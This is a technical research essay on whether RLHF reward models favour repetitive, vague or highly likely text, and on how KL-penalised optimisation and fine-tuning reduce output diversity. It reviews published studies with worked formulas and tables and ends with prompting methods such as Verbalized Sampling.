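A reward model's scores could rise with likelihood across ordinary answers and still be low for the most likely text, as human raters' scores are. Whether reward models fall into the likelihood trap therefore depends on how they score the most likely text. Repetition and vagueness need separate tests because looping text is almost always poor, whereas raters may sincerely prefer vague text, which is fluent and sometimes appropriate.

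### Repeated text

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested its reward models on hand-made pairs of summaries, each with one version intended to be better. The table shows how often each of the two reward models scored that version higher.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | The same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
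| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| The post's title | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Human-written summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both models preferred the single title to the doubled one more than half the time. But the larger model, which did better on swapped roles and shuffled sentences, still chose the doubled title in 41.6% of cases.

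A likelihood metric would have given a much more lopsided result. Suppose a title has ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and repeating it adds ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The single title then has a total log-probability of −23.0 and a mean of −2.30, while the doubled title has a total of −25.3 and a mean of −1.26. The mean would favour the doubled title almost every time, and the sum the single one. Neither reward model behaved like the mean, which rewards repetition.

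Length could partly explain why the doubled title scored well. The human-written summaries in the dataset have 24 to 48 tokens, and doubling a short title brings it closer to that range. Among ordinary samples, both reward models also tended to give slightly higher scores to longer summaries. But this tendency was about equally strong in both models, so it does not explain why the larger one scored the doubled title more favourably. There was only one reward model of each size, so that difference could also be due to chance variation in training.

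The test is also mild, because the title appears only twice rather than in a loop, and readers might find the second copy only slightly annoying. By comparison, GPT-2's perplexity continued to improve when He and colleagues appended 30 copies of a phrase.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested repetition on more recent reward models in *reWordBench*. They altered the answer pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. One alteration, StressTest, appends an empty phrase such as "and true is true" five times. They tested ten leading models, seven with a scoring head and three that choose between answers through a prompt.

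StressTest cannot show whether repetition raises a reward, because it treats both answers in a pair alike and records only which one wins. If the repeated phrase $s$ adds the same amount $c$ to the reward of any answer, then

$$r(x, y_w + s) - r(x, y_l + s) = \big[r(x, y_w) + c\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

A reward model that gave a large bonus to repeated phrases would therefore pass. Appending the phrase to only one answer and recording the change in its score would measure $c$ directly.

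The broader results of Wu and colleagues are still relevant because they show that reward models can be much less accurate on unusual text. Swapping the answer formats of mathematical solutions lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. On chat answers, the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3%, averaged over all alterations. A correlation between reward and likelihood on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how reward models score looping text, which is further from the training data than most of these alterations.

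### A stock ending

The last row of the table is for summaries with a generic phrase, "What should I do?", at the end. The posts come from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not normally ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the summary with the phrase in 65.7% of cases, and the larger one in 25.5%.

In other parts of the dataset, such an ending is often right. For example, the human-written summary of a post about a first date ends by asking what to bring and what to do. The question is common across summaries, so $\log p(y)$ is fairly high, but it does not fit the posts above. A scorer that responds to how common a phrase is and overlooks how well it fits would probably have the same preference as the smaller model.

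The preference could also come entirely from the labels. If labellers often preferred summaries that included the writer's question, a weak reward model could learn that such questions are good without learning when they apply. Measuring the log-probability of the added words given each post would help distinguish the two explanations. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but penalised the doubled title less, so a reward model's scores for repetition and stock phrases evidently don't always change together.

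### Vague answers

More recently, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested genericness in full-length answers. It defines vagueness as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, an answer that exercise supports health and enhances well-being would be vague, while an explanation of how it reduces visceral fat and the risk of diabetes would be specific.

The researchers used 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, and had GPT-4o write an answer to each. They then created each test pair in two steps:

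1. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to touch on a wider range of aspects without much detail. This became the vague version.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the vague version to be concrete again, going deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length. This became the specific version.

The comparison did not include the original answer. Rewriting can introduce other changes, such as a different tone, and a reward model might have reacted to those changes if GPT-4o had rewritten only the vague version.

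Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and trained on the Skywork preference data, chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this modest preference is only just distinguishable from an even split. Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

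The reward models disagreed with the human majority in over 50% of these pairs, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features in the study. That figure needs some care. Let $h$ be the share of pairs in which people prefer the vague version. A scorer that picks the vague version 61% of the time, with no regard to what people think of the particular pair, would disagree with them at a rate of

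$$0.61\,(1-h) + 0.39\,h = 0.61 - 0.22\,h.$$

For any $h$ below one half, this lies between 50% and 61%. The disagreement therefore suggests that the reward models' scores barely reflected what people disliked about these answers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models systematically favoured what people disliked.

Three of the paper's own researchers judged the pairs, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about, which may have made them stricter about vagueness than ordinary users. Their verdicts were fairly consistent, with a weighted agreement rate of 85.7%. Under the study's weighting, this means they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest.

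Formatting may account for some of the preference. In the study's example of a failure, the vague answer covers eight topics under separate headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is ordinary prose. In a separate test, the models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time. If GPT-4o often formatted vague answers as lists, the reward models may have been responding to the lists.

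The researchers trace such biases to preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers also suggest that vague statements go unpenalised in training because they are hard to prove wrong. But vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in the test pairs, where people favoured vague answers much less than the reward models did. The models therefore seem unlikely to have learned to favour vagueness directly from the labels, though they could have learned it indirectly, through lists or broad coverage.

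The study did not measure likelihood. Vague answers may well be more predictable, since stock phrases are often easier to guess than specific facts. But the specific versions were also fluent text written by GPT-4o, so the difference could be small.

### Open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* compared likelihood and reward with human ratings of the same answers. The study collected 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users and found that different models answer them in very similar ways. When 25 models each wrote 50 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", most answers fell into two groups, a larger one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver. The study does not establish whether reward models contribute to this similarity.

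The team chose 50 of the requests, selected 15 answers to each and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. It then correlated the average ratings with the sign-reversed perplexities of 56 language models, the scores of six reward models and the ratings of prompted judges. It repeated the analysis on answers with similar ratings, selected either within each request or across all requests.

| Answers | Perplexity | Reward models | Judges |
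|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 80%, per request | 0.365 | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| Most similar 40%, per request | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| Most similar 80%, all requests together | 0.247 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| Most similar 40%, all requests together | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |

The researchers conclude that all three kinds of score are poorly calibrated on answers that people find about equally good. Much of the drop is a statistical necessity, however. If a selection shrinks the spread of ratings to a fraction $u$ of its original size, a linear relation with correlation $\rho$ is expected to weaken to

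$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.33$ and $u = 0.3$, this gives 0.10, close to the 0.096 in the last row, even though the scorer is just as good as before. When the selection took place within each request, the correlation hardly changed for perplexity and fell only slightly for reward models.

The similar figures for perplexity and reward in the first row might suggest that the two scores measure the same thing. They do not establish this. If reward and likelihood correlate with human ratings at $\rho_{RH}$ and $\rho_{LH}$, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

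$$\rho_{RH}\,\rho_{LH} \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_{RH}^2)(1-\rho_{LH}^2)}.$$

For 0.330 and 0.361, the range runs from −0.76 to almost 1.

Two other results in the study suggest that the scores do differ. In a second task, people compared 500 pairs of answers to the same request. The difference in perplexity between the two answers had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.46 with their preferences, depending on the language model. The Tülu 3 reward model reached 0.40, but the other five reward models ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Perplexity therefore agreed with people better than most of the reward models did. Length may have raised the correlation for perplexity, since longer answers tend to be more predictable per token and people may also have preferred them.

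Reward scores and perplexity also diverged on controversial answers. Among the 120 answers with the most spread-out ratings, measured by entropy, the correlation with the average human rating fell to 0.170 for perplexity but only to 0.292 for reward models. Among the top 60, the figures were −0.030 and 0.175. Reward models had the higher correlation in the top 120 under five of the study's six measures of disagreement. The samples are small, but if reward scores simply reflected likelihood, their correlation should have fallen as much as perplexity's did.

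All the answers were ordinary samples, which the team chose for variety. The positive correlation between perplexity and human ratings therefore does not contradict the fall in quality at very high likelihood, and the data cannot show how reward models score text that likely.

### What "for the same reason" would require

The third premise is that reward models score repetitive or generic text too highly, and that they do so because the network assigns that text a high probability. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

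Repetition directly raises a metric such as the mean log-probability, because the copies are easy to predict. A reward model doesn't average token probabilities, so its score need not rise. Let $v$ be the change in the final hidden state when someone adds copies of a phrase to an answer. The reward changes by $w^{\top}v$, where $w$ holds the weights of the scoring head. With a frozen backbone, training raises this quantity when preferred answers lie further along $v$ than rejected ones, and lowers it in the opposite case. If the preference data include looping answers that labellers rejected, these pairs lower it, and the reward model learns to penalise loops. If the data contain hardly any loops, the result depends on what other changes $v$ resembles, such as added length. Repetition could then raise the reward in one model and lower it in another, which would fit the uneven results for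 doubled titles.

Reward models could still learn to favour likely text from the preference labels. Base models give the preferred answer the higher likelihood in somewhat more than half of preference pairs, so a reward head might learn a positive weight on predictability. If the hidden state represents predictability along a single direction, a linear head with that weight will keep increasing the reward as text becomes more predictable, even beyond the range of the training data.

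Whether a loop then gets a high score depends on what else the head has learned. Suppose reward rises by 1 point for each unit of mean log-probability, and a loop raises the mean by 1.5. If training also taught the model to subtract 4 points for repetition, the loop loses 2.5 points. If the training data included no repetitive text, the loop gains 1.5 points. Both reward models would show the same relation between reward and likelihood on ordinary text.

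This second case is the most plausible version of the third premise. Predictability would raise the reward score, as it raises a likelihood metric. But the reward model would have learned this association, which suitable training examples can offset, whereas in a likelihood metric the effect follows from the way the score is computed.

A reward model could prefer vague answers for several reasons. Labellers may value broad coverage or fail to notice missing detail, and the reward model may not distinguish vagueness from a list format. Any of these could produce the preference even if the model had no information about token probabilities. A preference for predictable wording could also produce it.

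Further training can reduce the preference for vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* continued training its reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was a vague rewrite. The models then chose vague answers about 30 points less often (95% interval 17 to 43), and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The training and test examples used the same rewriting instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that style.

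This result shows that pretraining does not make the preference permanent. But it does not identify the original cause, because new labels can override either a bias inherited from the backbone or one learned from earlier labels.

Wu and colleagues used a different kind of extra training, which penalises a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the likelihood, so this training should also weaken any dependence of reward on likelihood. The team did not measure likelihood, but a simple test would be to compare the slope of reward against likelihood before and after the training.

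### An experiment at the extreme

A decisive experiment would repeat the human rating study by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues and also score each answer with a reward model. For each prompt, researchers would collect answers with the same number of tokens, so that the sum and the mean of the log-probabilities rank them in the same order. The answers should cover the full range of likelihood under the reward model's backbone, from high-temperature samples to greedy output and deliberately repetitive text. About 25 ratings per answer, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, would reduce the noise that made the original curve of human ratings uncertain.

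With $L$ for the mean log-probability, the researchers could then fit a curve with a possible turning point to the rewards for each prompt:

$$r = a + bL + cL^2, \qquad L^{*} = -\frac{b}{2c} \quad (c < 0).$$

The researchers would fit a curve of the same form to the human ratings and compare the two peaks. If both peaks lie at about the same likelihood, reward models avoid the trap. If human ratings peak at −1.9 and rewards at −0.8, then reward rises as quality falls between those points. If rewards never fall as likelihood rises, the reward model behaves like a likelihood metric throughout. The researchers should also plot the raw averages, because a smooth curve could hide an abrupt change when text begins to loop.

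To identify the cause, they would need to vary likelihood separately from repetition and vagueness. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a paper on reward models for reasoning, offers a simple measure of repetition in its appendix on reward hacking. For sequences of $n$ words, it calculates

$$\text{Repetition-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}},$$

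and takes the larger of the values for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$. A title of ten different words scores 0, the same title written twice scores 0.47, and five copies of "and true is true" score 0.79.

Researchers could use this measure to find pairs of answers with equal likelihood but different amounts of repetition. If the reward model scored the repetitive answer lower, it would have learned something about repetition that likelihood does not capture. For vagueness, they could compare vague and specific answers, each at high and low likelihood. A specific answer can be likely if it states a well-known fact, and a vague one can be unlikely if its wording is odd. A reward model that favours vagueness itself would prefer the vague answers at either level of likelihood, while one that favours likelihood would prefer the likely answers, whether vague or specific.

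## What happens when a reward that contains likelihood is optimised

A slight preference for likely text may hardly matter when a reward model scores a single answer. Reinforcement learning can amplify it, because the KL penalty already favours text that the reference model finds likely. If the reward also rises with that likelihood, the reward and the penalty both push the policy towards likely text.

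### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The solution, on which DPO also relies, is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$, and multiplying by $\beta$, gives

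$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}) = \beta \log Z - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The expression in large brackets is the training objective. Because $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, the objective is highest when the left side is lowest. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$.

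If two answers have the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model.

### How likelihood counts twice

Now suppose that the reward contains likelihood, as in the model of typicality bias by Zhang, Yu and colleagues: $r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the solution becomes

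$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The 1 in the exponent comes from the KL penalty, and $\alpha/\beta$ comes from the reward. When $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent exceeds 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

Take three equally good jokes to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling gives about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. The policy now tells the first joke almost every time, although nobody considers it funnier than the others. The table shows how the result depends on $\beta$:

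| Setting | Exponent | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (α = 0), any β | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 6 | 0.952 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.05 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

The same solution can be written as

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + (\alpha + \beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

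In this form, likelihood has a weight of $\alpha + \beta$ relative to usefulness. For the third joke to become as probable as the first, it would have to be better by $0.6 \times \log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.55 reward points. Without the bias, 0.09 points would be enough. Weakening the KL penalty doesn't remove the bias, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy converges to the answer with the highest $r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

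### Why the published α does not fit this formula

The published estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, apply to the mean log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in this formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

If labellers respond to the mean log-probability per token, the likelihood term in the reward for an answer of $T$ tokens is only $(\alpha/T)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. For jokes of 20 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is about 1.29. The three jokes would then have probabilities of about 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, close to their starting values. Longer answers would have exponents closer to 1, although their total log-probabilities also differ more.

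A weight of 0.5 on the total log-probability would also give the looping text in the earlier example 70 more reward points than ordinary text of the same length, because its total log-probability was 140 higher. That is far more than any plausible difference in usefulness. A policy trained on such a reward would write mostly loops or empty answers. Chatbots don't, so either the weight on the total is tiny or the preference for likely text stops rising well before text becomes that likely.

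There is a further mismatch. The estimates of $\alpha$ come from the likelihoods of base models, whereas the reference model in RLHF has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers. With separate models, the solution is

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The bias then favours text that is likely under the base model, which sharpens the policy only to the extent that the two models agree. The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, so it is a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the policy than to a particular chatbot's probabilities.

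### A trade-off in text from trained models

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in large collections of text from a policy trained with RLHF, average reward and average log-probability under the prior model trade off against each other. The prior is the model before training on preferences, so it serves as the reference model. This result seems to contradict the expectation that, if a reward rises with likelihood, the text with the highest rewards will be the most likely.

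Their proposition concerns a collection of $N$ texts sampled from the ideal policy. With $p$ for the prior, it states that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(y_n) \approx -C,$$

where $C$ is the policy's entropy minus $\log Z$. The probability of missing this value by more than any fixed margin shrinks at least in proportion to $1/N$. For language models built as transformers, the standard design today, it shrinks exponentially.

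The proof starts from the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of its formula gives

$$\log \pi^{*}(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

In a large random sample, the average of $\log \pi^{*}(y)$ settles near minus the entropy, just as the share of heads in many coin flips settles near its expected value, so the average of the right side must settle there too. Among samples whose averages are near this constant, those with a higher average log-probability must have a lower average reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a drop of 5 in average log-probability corresponds to a gain of 0.5 in average reward.

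Tan and colleagues first checked the result on an artificial language with 1,000 possible texts. They built 1,000 collections of 100,000 samples each, spread evenly over ten ranges of average log-probability. Among the collections whose average information content was close to the entropy, average reward and average log-probability correlated at −0.92, but among individual texts, the rank correlation between reward and log-probability was 0.43.

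They then used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, together with the reward model and prior from the same training. The RLHF model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They resampled these answers to form 2,000 large collections per combination. The correlation was −0.93 across collections but again positive, at 0.38, across individual answers.

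A relation that reverses when data are grouped is an instance of Simpson's paradox. These invented numbers reproduce it with two sampling temperatures and two answers each:

| Temperature | Answer | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First | −60 | 1.0 |
| Low | Second | −20 | 3.0 |
| Low | **Average** | **−40** | **2.0** |
| High | First | −70 | 1.2 |
| High | Second | −30 | 3.2 |
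| High | **Average** | **−50** | **2.2** |

At each temperature, the likelier answer has the higher reward, but the higher temperature gives a lower average log-probability and a higher average reward. Higher temperatures also produced less likely text with higher rewards in the Llama 2 experiment.

The correlation of −0.93 is less informative than its size suggests. Averages of collections drawn at random from one fixed source correlate exactly as the individual texts do, so the reversal must come from differences between the 25 sampling settings. The 50,000 collections therefore supply, in effect, only 25 data points. The log-probabilities are also sums over tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. If higher temperatures produced longer answers and the reward model favoured length, that alone could create a negative correlation.

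### Why the sign depends on the texts

Under the ideal policy, an answer is more probable if it has a higher reward or a higher likelihood under the reference model. The policy therefore tends to produce answers with low reference likelihood only when their reward is high. As a result, reward and reference likelihood can be negatively related among answers from an optimised policy, even if they are unrelated or positively related among the reference model's own answers.

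The logarithmic form of the solution gives an exact condition. For answers to one prompt from the ideal policy,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \pi^{*}) = \operatorname{Var}(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \operatorname{Var}(r/\beta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\log \pi_{\text{ref}},\, r/\beta).$$

The covariance between reward and reference log-likelihood is negative whenever $\log \pi^{*}$ varies less than it would if the two were uncorrelated. Suppose $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $r/\beta$ each have a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is −0.28 if the standard deviation of $\log \pi^{*}$ is 12, and +0.28 if it is 16. Optimisation can produce either sign, depending on how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the answers it gives.

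This may help to explain why agreement between reward and log-probability fell below chance on OpenAI's optimised summaries, but nobody has tested that explanation on those data. The drop was small and nearly vanished after a rough adjustment for length, and the labellers' agreement with log-probability also fell. A better test would be to sample answers from the same policy before and after reinforcement learning, then compare how reward relates to reference likelihood among answers of equal length.

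A finished chatbot's answers are therefore a poor guide to whether its reward model favours likely text. Answers from the reference model, or from many unrelated writers, have not been selected in this way.

### Typicality bias and the loss of diversity

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that typicality bias would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, because the bias is in the preference data. Their derivation supports this as a possibility, but their measurements give reason to doubt that typicality bias is the main cause of mode collapse in practice.

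They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model family, write poems at different stages of its training. They measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before the model saw any preference pairs. Typicality bias in those pairs can explain at most the other 30%, although DPO still roughly halved the diversity that remained.

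Karouzos and colleagues likewise found large losses of diversity at supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3, and in Nik Khah and Bahreini's story-writing experiment, writing became more predictable mainly at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the loss to the training examples, which for the reasoning version came from only two other language models. When the developers retrained that version on examples from more sources, it regained a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost. The developers also made versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

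Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied how the loss of variety changes with model size. They asked base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and their official chat versions, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. Variety increased with size among the base models but mostly decreased with size among the chat versions.

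The official chat versions had also gone through preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning their own models. A model's stories became less varied as it fitted the example answers more closely and trained on more of them. They attribute this to the model copying the examples' narrow range of content along with their helpful style. To prevent it, they trained models to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself, then fine-tuned them in a way that didn't change how the models chose the description. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between the base model and the ordinary fine-tuned one.

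Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures how often two answers from the same source match. Before fine-tuning on real survey responses, three of four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough responses, all four came close to the human rate. Narrow training examples are therefore a better explanation for lost diversity than fine-tuning itself.

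### Collapse without any preference for likely text

KL-penalised training can also reduce diversity by itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under common settings, the optimal policy is narrow. The version published in 2026 traces this to two properties of the formula above.

When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. If one joke scores 0.1 higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy can then collapse onto a single joke even if $\alpha$ is zero. That joke need not be the most likely one, because a slight advantage in reward is enough.

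Answers with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If that model gives one correct solution a thousand times the probability of another, the ratio stays the same at any value of $\beta$. A narrow reference model therefore leads to a narrow trained model, and diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning is still missing after the next stage.

GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by raising the rewards of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, until all good answers have the same target probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second of the three jokes would need a bonus of 0.05 and the third a bonus of 0.09. In the notation of typicality bias, this means setting $\alpha$ to $-\beta$, which makes the exponent zero. The method increased diversity without lowering quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

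Other papers explain mode collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some diversity if the base model is reasonably capable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives a probability above zero to every answer that the reference model could produce.

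These claims conflict less than they appear to, because a penalty can preserve more diversity than no penalty and still leave very little. In the example above, the third joke had a probability of 0.004, which satisfies the proof but adds little variety.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when $\beta$ is small and a model cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, training may end in a narrower policy than the formula prescribes. This is because the objective then ranks a policy with even a slightly higher share of correct answers above one that stays closer to the base model's variety.

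Typicality bias and the other explanations make different predictions about equally good answers. For two such answers $a$ and $b$, the exponent is

$$\gamma = \frac{\log \pi^{*}(a) - \log \pi^{*}(b)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

If the KL penalty is the only influence and the two rewards are equal, $\gamma$ should be 1. Typicality bias should raise it above 1. Researchers could estimate $\gamma$ from open models by comparing log-probabilities just before and just after preference training, using answers of equal length that people rate as equally good. Noise in the ratings and incomplete optimisation would make the estimate less accurate, but the test would distinguish sharpening during preference training from narrowness that already existed.

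### Verbalized Sampling

Whatever the cause, a user can recover some variety by changing the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke if the prompt requests a single joke, but several different jokes if it requests a distribution of them.

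In their tests, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. They also tested a plain request for a list of five answers. The table shows average diversity scores across models, in percent:

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

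The plain list accounted for about 60% of the gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes, and asking for probabilities added the rest. When people rated diversity on a scale from 1 to 4, asking for probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain on poems and stories. Poems scored 1.90 with single answers, 2.07 with the list and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. Stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. For jokes, the list again accounted for most of the gain.

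Later comparisons found little or no advantage over a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for as many valid answers as possible. Its metric is the total quality score of all distinct answers, divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. The table gives the results for 50 answers, in percent. The simple questions have a short list of correct answers, such as the countries of North America, while the open-ended ones include requests for jokes. The last column gives results for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which goes in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message).

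| Model and questions | List, user's message | List with probabilities, user's message | List, system prompt | List with probabilities, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simple | 88.56 | 89.83 | 72.00 | 79.16 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 89.80 | 84.26 | 68.12 | 68.59 |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.00 | 9.24 | 8.91 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.01 | 8.65 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

The position of the request usually mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. A reward model scored the quality of answers to the open-ended questions, so any bias it has towards certain kinds of answer also affects this comparison.

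Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that a plain list often beat Verbalized Sampling and other earlier methods. They suggest their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the number of answers per list and because they collected up to 512 answers per prompt, compared with roughly 8 to 32 in earlier studies.

Their own method makes the random choices outside the language model. The model lists the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting, and the options for each. A random number generator picks one option at a time, and the model writes the answer to fit. On open-ended chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as diverse as 256 from list prompting, and about 12 were as diverse as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. These comparisons counted only answers of nearly normal quality or better. When the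 model had to choose "at random" from its own options, diversity fell by about half.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of a trained model to their pretrained weights. This made the model's answers more diverse, even when the prompt already used Verbalized Sampling.

The success of these prompts is weak evidence that typicality bias causes collapse, because a model that had become narrow for any other reason would also give more varied answers when asked for several different ones. In the Tülu experiment, Verbalized Sampling kept diversity at around 30% at every stage after the base model, including the supervised fine-tuning stage, which came before any training on preference data.
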